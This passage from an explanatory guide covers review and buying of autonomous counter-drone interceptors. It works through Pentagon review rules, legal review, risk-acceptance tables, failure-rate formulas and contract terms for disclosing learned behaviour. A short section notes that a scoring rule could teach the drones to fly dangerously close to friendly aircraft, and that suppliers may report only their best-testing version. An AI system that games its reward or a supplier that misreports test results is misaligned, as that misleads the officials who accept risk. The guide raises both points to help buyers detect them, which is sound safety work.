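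Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B for a major programme, and after the preliminary design review for other programmes. "Fielding" means making the weapon, even a prototype, available for operational use. The buyer could therefore test the interceptors at a range without the second approval, but would need it before using them to guard a working air base, even if it called that use an experiment.

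If the supplier has already finished development at its own expense, the senior officials may first see the weapon at the fielding review. By then the buyer may have signed the contract, and changes will cost more. It is better for a military service to ask the Department of Defense's Autonomous Weapon System Working Group earlier whether the weapon needs senior approval and what problems might come up in a review. The group's members represent the Joint Staff and offices responsible for policy, testing, law, acquisition, research and AI. Every member must be a federal employee or on active duty, so the supplier cannot be a member.

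The officials must also check that the weapon is consistent with the department's AI ethics principles. A reviewer should ask what project teams have done to comply. Four of the ten officials in the GAO survey said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, according to KJZZ. The director of the GAO's review pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction.

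If there is an urgent military need, any of the four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver covers the approvals and the checks in the table, but not the directive's separate requirements to test the weapon and have lawyers review it.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could complicate weapons review. The directive makes the secretaries of the military departments, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for review. Vincent reported that planners intended to confer with Congress about giving the new command its own acquisition powers. The command would be subject to the directive because it is part of the Pentagon, but the directive would need an update to make clear who submits the weapons the command buys.

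### How often the Pentagon has used the review

There is very little public evidence of how often the full review has been used. The policy dates from November 2012. Before its 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. DefenseScoop (2023) reported in October that the Pentagon was staying quiet about whether any reviews had taken place. No later figure appears to be public.

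The lack of reviews may have explanations other than evasion. Horowitz told reporters that the policy does not cover science and technology work, and Breaking Defense reported that even the most advanced autonomous weapons, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were still experimental at the time. Other programmes may have qualified for an exemption. The process may also have discouraged proposals, since Lawfare reports that some Pentagon leaders saw it as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems. Horowitz told Breaking Defense and other outlets that the 2023 revision was "not a major policy change", so it probably left some of these reasons in place.

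A buyer therefore has no public record of what evidence satisfied the officials for a similar weapon, or of whether they have ever turned one down.

### The exemptions

The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of use from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation, or a vehicle or vessel with people aboard, against time-critical or saturation attacks
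- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two exemptions for operator-supervised weapons apply only if the weapon attacks equipment and not people.

The interceptors seem to fit the exemption for installations. People work at the air base, the targets are drones, and an attack may last only 30 seconds. A raid could also saturate the defenses by bringing more drones than the defenders can handle one at a time. The remaining condition is that the interceptors are operator-supervised.

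An exempt weapon still has to meet the standard of human judgement and go through testing and legal review. The directive also calls for a written record that the exemption applies, made before formal development and again before fielding, but it does not specify what evidence the record must contain. A project office with a tight deadline could therefore record a weapon as "operator-supervised" based on the supplier's description.

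The exemption depends on how the force uses the weapon. If a commander wanted to station the interceptors at an unstaffed depot, or send them against the crews launching the drones, the installation exemption would no longer apply and the commander would need specific approval first.

### When the operator cannot stop an attack

The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can stop an engagement in time, even when the weapon has failed. The interceptors have a break-off button, but by the earlier estimate, the operator would stop only nine in 100 dangerous failures, and about three in 100 during a raid. The buyer therefore has to decide whether to still treat them as operator-supervised.

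One reason to say no is that the definition requires an ability to stop an attack before it causes a certain level of damage, and a button that usually works too late does not provide that. The ability must also exist when the weapon has failed, so a demonstration in which everything works is not enough evidence.

The exemption's purpose supports the same conclusion. It waives review by three senior officials for weapons that have an operator who can step in. If the interceptors were exempt but their operator could not step in, they would have neither safeguard. Exempting them would also give suppliers an easy way around the review, because adding a button costs much less than making a weapon that a person can supervise. NSPM-11 requires the military's AI to be controllable, so it would be odd to exempt a weapon because it has an operator who cannot control it.

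On the other side, the definition refers to what the weapon is *designed* to do. This could mean that the buyer should look at the engineering and leave the operator's performance to the tests, which apply to exempt weapons too. Classification by measured performance is also unstable. The same interceptors might count as supervised with eight drones per operator and unsupervised with 12, or change category when a tired crew came on shift. The directive sets no minimum for the share stopped.

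A more serious objection is that the exemption's drafters must have expected operators to miss things, because they wrote it for time-critical and saturation attacks, in which nobody can check every target. Few of the weapons it was meant for would qualify if an operator had to be able to stop nearly every mistaken attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide about one aircraft, and a raid by dozens of drones would allow far less time for each. The base would also remain undefended during the extra review.

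This objection shows that the operator does not have to catch every failure, but the definition still limits the damage, so a nominal operator is not necessarily enough. The buyer can therefore test whether the operator can stop the whole group before the damage reaches that limit.

For example, suppose a shared fault makes one interceptor after another attack a friendly aircraft. A new attack begins every three seconds and takes ten seconds to reach its target, and the operator needs 12 seconds to recognise the pattern and halt all 40 interceptors (invented figures). Four attacks will have begun by then, but only the first will have hit and the operator stops the other three. That is a much better result than the estimate for isolated failures suggests. The damage may be acceptable if the first target was a cheap reconnaissance drone, but almost certainly not if it was an aircraft with a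 crew. Halting the group also leaves the base without interceptors during the raid.

On what seems the best reading of the directive, the operator's ability must be real but need not extend to every attack. Before claiming the exemption, the buyer should have the approving official define unacceptable damage, then run the planted-fault trial with both isolated and shared faults and put the results in the written record. If the operators cannot keep damage below the limit, the buyer should ask the working group for advice and prepare for the senior review. Stopping only a small share of failures is not decisive if failures are very rare or cause little harm, but it does mean the buyer cannot cite the operator as the reason for skipping the review.

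On the invented figures, the interceptors should not be exempt if they could attack crewed aircraft. Adding staff alone would not change this, because five operators would raise the share stopped only to 0.4. The buyer could limit the interceptors to times and areas with no crewed aircraft, or program a boundary they cannot cross. It could also remove the autonomous mode and have the operator select each incoming flight, which would make the system semi-autonomous and exempt on other grounds.

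Under that last option, a semi-autonomous weapon can propose and rank targets as long as the operator keeps control of the selection. But an operator who accepts each proposal within a second would meet the formal definition while providing very little protection. The buyer should therefore plant some wrong proposals in the trial and count how many the operators reject.

Sending the interceptors to the senior review would put the decision before officials who know that the operator is a weak safeguard and can demand stronger limits or better evidence, though it would not make the operator any faster. If the base cannot wait for the review, using the waiver is more honest than claiming a doubtful exemption, because a named official has to decide that the need is urgent.

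### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so it covers finished weapons bought from a foreign supplier. The treaty does not prescribe a method for the review.

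The United States signed but never ratified the protocol, and it reviews its weapons under its own policy. The Department of Defense requires a legal review when a service acquires or modifies autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, including exempt ones. For counter-drone weapons, Hegseth wants lawyers to finish this review within 10 days of receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

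A legal reviewer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether the force can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. With the interceptors, the difficult part is directing them. A reviewer can assess the explosive in a conventional shell from its specification, but a specification does not show what a learned target recogniser will mistake for an attacking drone. The reviewer needs evidence of behaviour, including:

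- what the interceptors will attack, where, and which civilian aircraft fly nearby
- how often they mistake each kind of protected object for a hostile drone, and under what conditions testers measured this
- what they do when they lose the radio link or meet an unfamiliar object
- how many planted faults the operators stopped in time
- which software version produced the results, and whether it continues to learn in use

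The reviewer should ask for the errors in each category and the number of examples behind them, because a high overall accuracy figure can hide frequent errors in a rare category. Suppose testers show the recogniser 10,000 objects, including 50 medical helicopters, and it labels 25 of the helicopters hostile but everything else correctly. Its overall accuracy is 99.75 per cent, yet it would attack half the medical helicopters it encountered.

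The lawyer may approve the weapon only under certain conditions, such as use inside closed military airspace. The commander and operator must receive these conditions in a form they can apply. If the force later wants to use the interceptors near a civilian airport, the earlier approval may not apply.

A weapon can pass the legal review and still be too unsafe to buy. The law of war mainly protects civilians, the wounded and others who are not fighting, and generally does not forbid a force from hitting its own aircraft by mistake. An interceptor that sometimes attacked friendly jets could therefore pass. That danger is a matter for the safety tests and for the official who accepts the remaining risk.

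### The British approach

Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 applies to the weapons it buys. The Ministry of Defence also has a policy covering all military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which it published in November 2024. Project teams assess the risk that an AI system poses, and higher-risk systems need more senior approval. Defence organisations also appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers to oversee how they apply the policy. A buyer should take the exact risk classes and signatories from the edition in force when the project starts.

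In the American procedure, by contrast, the category of weapon and its intended use determine whether senior officials take part. A British project team can send a risky purchase to a senior official without first settling whether the interceptors are "operator-supervised". It can treat the operator's weakness as one factor that raises the risk.

The British approach still depends on what the team assumes about the operator. If the team overestimates the share the operator stops, it could put the interceptors in a lower risk class and send them to a less senior official, so it needs the trial results before it assigns the class.

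## Setting risk tolerance when the operator cannot be counted on

The approving official must choose a risk tolerance, T, the highest rate of serious unintended harm per sortie that the force will accept from the interceptors. In the example, T is 1 in 10,000 (invented, like every figure for the interceptors). How often the interceptors may fail depends on how many failures the operator stops. If the operator stops nearly all of them, even fairly unreliable interceptors can meet T, but if the operator stops hardly any, the interceptors must be very reliable.

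US programmes have a standard method for judging such risks, and it already requires more work on software that nobody can stop in time. But its classes are so broad that harm can increase ninefold without changing class, so the buyer also needs a calculation.

### Severity and probability

The method comes from MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). A project's engineers list the hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to accidental death, injury or damage. They estimate the risk from each one, reduce it where they can and check that the measures they took work. A named official then accepts the risk that remains.

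Risk combines the severity of an accident with its probability:

| Probability | Catastrophic (a death, or a loss of $10 million or more) | Critical (three people in hospital, or $1–10 million) | Marginal (lost working days, or $100,000–$1 million) | Negligible (anything less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
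| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The severity classes also cover permanent disability and environmental damage. The numerical boundaries are examples from an optional appendix, and each programme has to document the ones it uses.

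An interceptor that hit a crewed aircraft would probably kill someone, so the severity is "catastrophic". At 1 in 10,000 sorties the probability is "remote", which makes the risk "serious". But the Department of Defense also lets programmes count accidents per flight hour or over the life of one item. If each interceptor flies 200 sorties in its life, the same T gives each drone a 2 per cent chance of causing such an accident. That probability counts as "probable", which makes the risk "high" although the drone is the same. The buyer should therefore choose the unit before the risk is classified, and write it next to T.

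The standard is old and may soon be replaced. The current text is Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which a standards catalogue still listed as active in June 2026. Hales presented the steps towards a draft of a new version, MIL-STD-882F, in October 2023. A year later, DeLuca reported that specialists had found 62 gaps in the existing standard, and that the Air Force would prepare version F if a joint working group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved. Version F does not appear to have been published, so a buyer should take the exact wording from Change 1 and check for a newer version before signing a contract.

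### Software that nobody can stop in time

The table works best for parts with a record of past failures. The Department of Defense accepts that engineers cannot estimate software reliability as they do hardware reliability, because most software is specific to one application and has no such record. In a presentation on fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to the failures that could cause it), Smith noted that analysts typically assume the software always fails. On that assumption, the interceptors' operator would have to stop 9,999 out of 10,000 dangerous actions to stay within T. No operator could do that, so other barriers would have to provide the safety.

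The standard's alternative is to classify software by how much it controls and whether anyone can intervene. Each category, combined with the severity of the possible accident, gives a level of rigour from 1 (most work) to 5 (none):

| Software control category | Level if catastrophic | Level if critical |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: no assured way to detect a fault and step in before an accident | 1 | 1 |
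| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: someone must complete the command, and there are independent backups | 2 | 3 |
| 4. Influential: the software informs decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test safety in depth. At level 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at level 3 they can skip the design analysis too. Level 4 requires only safety tests.

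"Autonomous" means something different here than in Directive 3000.09, where it depends on who selects the target. The interceptors could qualify as operator-supervised under the directive and still belong in category 1, because their operator usually acts too late.

When an accident would be critical, losing the ability to intervene moves the software from level 2 to level 1 and adds the analysis of the code. When an accident would be catastrophic, the software is at level 1 whether or not an operator can intervene, so the interceptors' supplier would have to do all of this work even if an effective operator had a break-off button. The level would fall only if the software could not complete an attack without someone's action and had independent backups. If a project team skips level 1 work, it has to record the software's contribution to the risk as high, and the programme manager must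 either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk.

The standard's optional guidance also counts human action as a safeguard. If a software defect could cause a catastrophic or critical accident, the risk is high when no independent safeguard remains, serious with one, medium with two and low with three. Removing an operator who is the only safeguard would therefore raise the risk from serious to high. But the method counts safeguards without measuring how well they work, so an operator who stops nine failures in 100 could lower the risk rating as much as one who stops 90.

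The standard's order of preference for reducing risk is more useful here. The first choice is to design the hazard out, followed by changing the design to reduce it, adding engineered devices that interrupt an accident, providing warnings, and finally using procedures and training. The Department of Defense advises against relying on procedures and training alone when an accident could be catastrophic or critical. For the interceptors, a programmed boundary should therefore take priority over better operator training.

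Engineers could analyse every line of code and still not know when an interceptor would attack a friendly jet, because its learned behaviour depends mostly on the network's weights. Extra rigour does not remove this difficulty, so the buyer has to specify what evidence about training and behaviour will make up for it. Otherwise, the supplier can complete the level 1 work without answering the main safety question.

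### Who may accept the risk

The higher the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. In the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering, the levels are:

- **High:** the military service's top acquisition executive, or the acquisition executive for the whole department
- **Serious:** an official at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes
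- **Medium and low:** the programme manager

Before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, a representative of the users must formally agree. The representative must be at a level equivalent to the accepting official's, so a programme manager cannot settle the matter with a junior officer from the unit. The interceptors' users are the air-defence crews, but the people most exposed to a mistake may be pilots from another command or an allied air force. A buyer would be wise to get the pilots' agreement too, although the instruction does not require it.

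The Air Force redesignated all its program executive officers as portfolio acquisition executives on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), a notice on an Air Force acquisition website. AFACPO also noted that Congress had ordered the replacement in its defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026. Serious risks in the Air Force therefore presumably now go to these executives.

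They also have new reasons to accept risk. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, wants to give them more freedom to trade off requirements so that systems arrive on time. He described "an overall shift from a culture of compliance to one of calculated risk-taking" in Army Times' *Pentagon wants calculated risk culture in weapons buying revamp* (2025). An executive who may both relax a requirement and accept the resulting risk needs to see how that risk was calculated.

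### The permitted failure rate

Let r be the failure rate, meaning how often per sortie an interceptor starts an action that would cause serious unintended harm if nobody stopped it. The operator stops a share m of these actions, so a share of 1 − m goes through:

harm rate = r × (1 − m)

The harm rate must not exceed T. The highest failure rate the buyer can permit is therefore:

r = T / (1 − m)

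With T at 1 in 10,000, the earlier estimates of m give these limits:

| Arrangement | m | Permitted r |
|---|---|---|
| One operator for each drone, as in the base's earlier system | 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Five operators with eight drones each | 0.4 | 1 in 6,000 |
| One operator with 40 drones | 0.09 | 1 in 9,100 |
| One operator with 40 drones during a raid | 0.03 | 1 in 9,700 |
| Nobody able to intervene | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |

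The 40 interceptors are allowed about 1.1 failures in 10,000 sorties, compared with ten for the earlier system, so they have to be about nine times as reliable to be equally safe.

Errors in estimating m matter much more when m is high than when it is low. A buyer who assumed 0.09 when the operator stopped nothing would exceed T by only 10 per cent. But if the buyer assumed 0.95 and accepted drones that failed once in 500 sorties, and the operator stopped only 0.9 of the failures, the harm would be double the limit. A buyer who relies on a good operator should therefore use the lower end of the trial's confidence interval. If operators stopped 90 planted faults out of 100, the interval would run from about 82 to 95 per cent. At 82 per cent, the buyer could accept one failure in about 1,800 sorties, rather than the one in 1,000 acceptable at 90 per cent.

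The formula can also mislead, because r and m are not independent. Suppose that, with one operator for each drone, ten dangerous actions occur in 10,000 sorties. In nine, the drone swerves visibly, and operators stop 98 per cent of such failures. In the tenth, it flies smoothly towards the wrong aircraft, and operators stop only 10 per cent of failures of this kind. The expected number of harmful events is 9 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.08, so m is about 0.89 overall.

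The supplier then eliminates the swerves. The failure rate falls tenfold, but the expected harm falls only to 0.9 events, because the remaining failures are the ones operators miss. A buyer who kept using the old m would calculate about 0.11 events, an eighth of the true figure. The buyer should therefore re-estimate m whenever r falls, and the trial should report m separately for each kind of failure.

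The approving official should also see T expressed as accidents per year. If each of the 40 interceptors flies once a day, one serious accident in 10,000 sorties means one every 250 days on average. At the same rate, an older system that flew four sorties a day would have averaged one in almost seven years. Cheap drones encourage a force to fly more, and under a per-sortie limit, total harm can rise with the number of sorties. An official who finds an accident every 250 days unacceptable should choose a lower T.

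### Holding the limit or raising it

Suppose the lowest failure rate the supplier can offer is one in 1,000 sorties. With one operator for 40 drones, the harm rate would be 9.1 in 10,000 sorties, or one serious accident about every four weeks.

The buyer can keep T fixed and require a safer system. The supplier could make the drones more reliable, add programmed boundaries or give the operator more time. If none of this is enough, the buyer can reduce the number of drones or refuse the purchase. All these options require more money or time, or reduce capability, but they don't change the accepted level of harm.

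The other course is to raise T because the mission is urgent. This can be justified, since deaths from enemy drones count as much as deaths from friendly fire. A commander who expects a raid every week might reasonably accept a higher rate of accidents than one who expects a raid once a year. But raising T means accepting more accidental deaths without improving the drones, so the record should show whether T was raised or the drones were improved.

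Under the US rules, the official with authority over the resulting level of risk makes the decision, with the users' agreement. The supplier has no say, and neither the programme manager nor the operator's commander can decide alone when the risk is serious or high. Britain and Australia assign authority differently, so buyers there have to find out whose approval they need.

A project can also raise T without anyone deciding to. If it keeps the earlier requirement of one failure in 1,000 sorties and describes the operator as a safeguard, it has in effect accepted nine times as much harm. The change would not show in the risk table, because 1 in 10,000 and 9.1 in 10,000 are both "remote" and the risk is serious in each case. The Department of Defense requires officials to accept a risk again if evidence after fielding shows it is higher than they had recognised, but a team that checks only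 the risk class could conclude that nothing has changed. The signed record should therefore give T, r and m as numbers, so that readers can see when a poor trial result contradicts the earlier approval.

### When all 40 fail together

The formula gives an average per sortie, which is a poor guide to how many failures occur at once. Because all 40 interceptors run the same neural network, a condition such as low sun can cause many of them to make the same error together. Spare drones protect a force against broken motors, because motors rarely break at the same time, but not against an error that every drone shares.

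Suppose two versions of the group each have the permitted failure rate of 1 in 9,100 per sortie, and all 40 drones fly one sortie in each raid. In the first version, the drones fail independently, so two or more would fail in the same raid about once in 106,000 raids. In the second, a rare condition makes all 40 fail together once in 9,100 raids, and nothing else goes wrong. Both versions have the same average failure rate per sortie, so both appear to meet T, but the second can attack every friendly aircraft within reach at the same moment.

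The operator's share also changes when the same fault affects many systems. In the earlier example, where the mistaken attacks began one after another, the operator halted the group after 12 seconds and only one attack hit. If the operator had taken 20 seconds, four would have hit. If a raid had already put all 40 systems in the air and the fault had struck them in the same second, every attack would have arrived ten seconds later, before the halt. None of these results can be predicted from a value of m measured on isolated faults.

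The standard offers limited help. It describes probability separately for a single item and for a fleet, but its worst severity class begins at one death, so it rates an accident that kills one pilot and one that kills 20 as equally catastrophic. One design feature it suggests is N-version design, in which developers produce several versions of the same software in the hope that they will not share faults. The supplier could train two different networks and load each into half the interceptors. This would help less if both networks learned in the same simulator, since they could pick up the same false pattern.

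The buyer therefore needs a second limit, on harm from a single event. For the interceptors, the official might accept two or more unintended strikes in the same raid no more than once in 100,000 raids. The group with independent failures would just meet this limit, while the group with shared failures would exceed it elevenfold, even though both have the same average.

No affordable trial could demonstrate a rate that low, so the buyer has to meet the limit mainly through design. One option is a programmed cap on how many interceptors can attack while crewed aircraft are within reach. A cap of one would limit the damage from a shared error even if the operator did nothing, but the base would lose most of its defence whenever its own jets were flying. A boundary that the interceptors cannot cross, set to keep them away from the jets' routes, would preserve more of that defence.

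The buyer's chosen barrier must not depend on the component whose failure it guards against. A rule against attacking friendly aircraft is useless if a faulty learned recogniser decides which aircraft are friendly. A boundary based on the drone's position avoids that problem, although an enemy could jam the satellite signals that supply the position. If this happens, the flight computer should break off the attack, and the buyer should test that it does.

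### Whether one standard should apply to everything

Requirements written for interceptors could keep less dangerous systems out of service. *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026), published in The Strategist by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), argues this about electronic warfare systems. Its author, whose company works on the technology, describes "cognitive" systems that observe radio signals, choose a response such as jamming and learn from each encounter. Older systems match signals against a stored library that engineers may update every quarter. A cognitive system can change its models hourly and respond to signals that are new to it.

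Militaries plausibly need such systems. According to The Strategist, about ten drone operators put two NATO battalions out of action in half a day during a 2025 exercise in Estonia, and the defenders lacked electronic warfare good enough to stop the drones. If officials refuse a useful jammer because nobody can predict everything it will do, soldiers may be harmed as a result.

The author objects to Australian policy requiring a system's outputs to be traceable to its inputs and holding an identifiable official accountable for the results. Not even the leading AI developers can trace an output through billions of parameters, and officials who must answer for a system they cannot predict will reasonably decline to field it. The author accepts this standard for weapons that kill, but not for an unarmed jammer with a reversible effect.

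The policy's text partly supports the complaint. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires AI technologies to be traceable, with no lower standard for less dangerous ones, but does not define "traceable". A strict reading would require someone to explain how the network turned a signal into a response, which may be impossible. A looser reading would require only a record of each signal, the response and the model version, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. A learning jammer could satisfy the looser reading, but a cautious official cannot be sure that this reading is correct.

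The Australian Department of Defence's policy allows different controls for different dangers, so a jammer does not necessarily face the same acquisition rules as an autonomous weapon. The policy requires controls "proportionate to likely and potential consequences", including unintended ones. It separately requires legal advice on AI in weapon systems, because Article 36 may require a review. Accountable officers must document and accept a system's risks and limitations, but they need not predict every output. The policy does not specify, however, that traceability requirements also vary with the danger.

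The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons ties its requirements for safety features, and for technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain, to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. The risk table also grades harm by its consequences. A brief interruption to a civilian phone link would normally be negligible, so the risk would be no more than medium even if it happened in over a tenth of uses, and a programme manager could accept it. Software that nobody could stop would need only safety tests if the worst result was negligible.

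The formula also allows for failures of different severity. Suppose an official accepts one brief interruption per 100 uses of a jammer. If nobody can intervene, m is 0 and the jammer may fail once in 100 uses, about 90 times the rate allowed for the interceptors. The buyer can set this limit without assuming that an operator is watching, and can work with much weaker evidence.

But the grade has to depend on the worst credible effect, not on the label "non-lethal". The author concedes that a jammer can disrupt civilian communications. One that blocked an ambulance's radio or an airliner's navigation could contribute to deaths. A system that keeps learning might also start transmitting on frequencies it never used in tests. The official would need a separate, much lower T for those effects. A fixed filter in the transmitter could block the protected frequencies whatever the software learned,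 and the looser limit could then apply to the rest of the jammer's behaviour.

The author would base accountability on the quality of testing and how people supervise the system, much as the law judges soldiers by whether they acted reasonably. That is a fair test of an official's conduct if supervision counts only to the extent that someone has measured it. An official who approved the jammer with a filter, a stated T and an honest m of zero would have a better defence than one who relied on an operator without checking what that operator could stop.

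## Writing disclosure of learned behaviour into the contract

The approving official chooses T, and the buyer can measure m at the console. But much of what anyone knows about the failure rate, r, is in the supplier's files, which hold the training data, the simulator and the records of earlier versions that went wrong. Disclosure terms in the contract set out what the supplier must hand over or open to inspection about the system's training, behaviour and failures. Without them, the supplier can deliver 40 working interceptors, keep its files closed and still meet every obligation.

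### Three things to ask for

The buyer can ask how the developers trained the interceptors, what they have seen them do, and for access to find out more.

| Demand | What it reveals | How to verify it | What a supplier will object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: data sources, scoring rule, simulator, versions | Which conditions the training covered and which actions earned points | Inspect a sample of the data; rerun part of the training; match the delivered weights to the record | The scoring rule and simulator are trade secrets; other companies own some of the data |
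| Observed behaviour: test results by condition, known failures, unexpected behaviour | Where the interceptors have already gone wrong, and where nobody has looked | Compare the report with the raw logs; repeat a sample of the tests | Rivals or enemies could exploit a list of failures; results from old versions mislead |
| Access: the model, simulator and logs, and the right to test independently | Answers to questions that the supplier never asked | Try the access before signing; check that the test copy matches the software in the drones | Testers could copy the model or misread the results; supporting them takes engineers' time |

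Each demand can miss a fault that another would catch. Suppose the simulator never placed the sun less than 20 degrees above the horizon (an invented figure, like all those for the interceptors). The training record would show the gap but not its effect. The supplier's test results could look excellent if its testers used the same simulator. With access, the buyer's testers could lower the simulated sun to five degrees and see how the interceptor performs, although they would still need outdoor trials to know whether the simulated glare was realistic.

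The scoring rule deserves particular attention because it shows what the training encouraged. If a hit earned 100 points and passing close to a friendly aircraft lost 20, a policy would gain points on average by flying close whenever this raised the chance of a hit by more than 20 percentage points. A buyer could quickly work this out from the rule, and testers would then know to check whether the interceptors had learned to do it.

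The supplier should also disclose how many versions it tested, how each performed and how it chose among them, because a supplier trains many versions and naturally presents the one that tested best. If 20 versions each fail once in 100 engagements on average, and the supplier tests each in 100 engagements, about seven will show no failures by luck. A buyer who saw only one of those seven reports would think the interceptors much safer than they are.

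The buyer also needs to know that the reported results came from the same software it receives. The supplier can calculate a fingerprint, a short code derived from the file of weights, and print it in the test report. The buyer can then compare it with the code calculated from the file in each drone. The two codes will differ if even one weight has changed.

For most safety questions, testers need to run the model but not read its weights, which would tell them little. In negotiation, the buyer can therefore offer, for example, to accept a locked copy that runs in any simulator but that nobody can open. Another company could not use a locked copy to retrain the interceptors if the supplier went out of business, so a buyer who wants that protection has to ask for more and will probably pay for it.

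### From a request to a deliverable

In the solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid, the buyer can require each bidder to submit a training record and a list of known failures for the current version of its system. But if the buyer deducts marks for each listed failure, the company that searched least for failures will look best. It is better to mark bidders on how thoroughly they searched and to estimate the failure rate from trials.

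The contract then has to list what the supplier must deliver. US defence contracts do this in a contract data requirements list, which sets out each document or file, its contents and its due date. The Department of Defense's *Understanding and Leveraging Data Rights in DoD Acquisitions*, an older leaflet for purchasing staff, warns that the standard clauses on data rights do not require delivery, so each contract must require it separately. It adds that "mere access may not protect the Government's interests". For instance, a right to inspect the simulator at the supplier's office could be useless during a dispute.

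If the buyer is unsure what it will need, the leaflet suggests a priced option. The contract could let the buyer demand the full training data within five years for a fixed sum. Without the option, the buyer would have to bargain for the data after an accident, when no other company could supply them.

In *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data*, the law firm Burr & Forman says suppliers should expect more precise requests. It attributes the change to an updated manual on technical data, read with the Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025). The firm advises bidders to match each deliverable to the rights that come with it and to list anything they will deliver with less than unlimited rights. The buyer of the interceptors should read that list before choosing a winner, since a restriction on the simulator could rule out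 an independent test.

### Data rights and model weights

US rules distinguish between possessing a file and having the right to use it. For products developed for the government, the rights depend largely on who paid for the development. The government generally gets unlimited rights to what it funded entirely, much narrower rights to what the supplier funded, and something in between when both contributed. Narrow rights can prevent the buyer from passing a file to an outside laboratory. Commercial software usually comes with the seller's ordinary licence, which may forbid independent testing altogether.

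The rules also depend on the type of file, and it is unclear whether model weights are a computer program or a database. The standard clause on technical data, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Rights in Technical Data—Other Than Commercial Products or Commercial Services* (2023), defines a computer program as a set of instructions, rules or routines that can make a computer perform operations. It defines a computer database as a collection of data that a computer can process, and excludes databases from its definition of software.

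The interceptors' weights could be classed as technical data or as software. They resemble a database because they are a long list of numbers, but they also determine how the drones fly, as a program would. A lawyer could also argue that the weights are material needed to recreate the software, which the clause counts as software. The classification matters because technical data and software come under different standard clauses, with different restrictions on what the supplier developed at its own expense. The National Law Review concluded that these clauses were not designed for AI and that model weights are hard to fit into their categories, and sometimes do not fit at all.

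The regulation is changing. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* sets out revised text for the defence rules but keeps technical data and computer software as categories. A buyer should take the wording of any standard clause from the version in force when it issues the solicitation.

Some purchases may fall outside the standard clauses. The Pentagon's preferred route for buying software now uses "other transactions" as one of two default ways to invite offers. Because these agreements are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, the parties have to negotiate the data rights themselves.

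In either case, the buyer can avoid most of the uncertainty by naming the weights, scoring rule, simulator, training data and logs in the contract. The contract can state whether the supplier delivers each item or only opens it to inspection, who may use it, and for what purpose. A court would then have less need to decide whether weights are software. The supplier also benefits, because a vague clause could give the government broader rights to the model than the supplier meant to sell.

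### New findings and omissions

A disclosure made at delivery goes out of date even if the software stays the same. Another customer may discover that the interceptors chase gliders, or the supplier may find an old fault while training the next version. The contract should therefore require the supplier to report newly found behaviour, wherever anyone observed it, for as long as the buyer uses the system. Suppliers will object that other customers' operations are confidential. The buyer can accept a report that leaves out the customer, date and place, provided it describes the conditions and what the interceptor did.

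The duty needs a threshold, or the buyer will receive hundreds of reports about small deviations and miss the serious one. For the interceptors, the contract could require the supplier to report within 24 hours any behaviour that might lead to an attack on a crewed aircraft or a person, and to cover everything else in a monthly summary. The supplier should report before it has found the cause, so that the commander can ground the interceptors in the meantime.

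Remedies for failing to disclose a fault have to outweigh what the supplier gains by staying silent. Suppose that reporting a fault would delay delivery and cost the supplier $300,000, and that the buyer has a one in four chance of discovering the fault on its own. A supplier that cared only about money would stay silent unless discovery would cost it more than $1.2 million. If independent testing raised the chance of discovery to three in four, that threshold would fall to $400,000.

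The buyer can claim the cost of repeating tests, correcting the fault and protecting the base by other means. Courts may refuse to enforce a sum so large that it punishes the supplier instead of compensating the buyer. The buyer can also hold back part of the price until the tests are complete, or reserve the right to reject the delivery or end the contract.

These remedies should apply only when a supplier hides a failure. If every disclosed fault led to a penalty, engineers would have a reason not to look for faults. Because it is hard to prove what a company knew, the duty to disclose should cover anything in the supplier's records, even if no manager had read them.

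### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an invented example for the 40 interceptors. A lawyer would have to adapt it to the applicable law and the rest of the contract.

> **Disclosure of learned behaviour (illustrative)**
>
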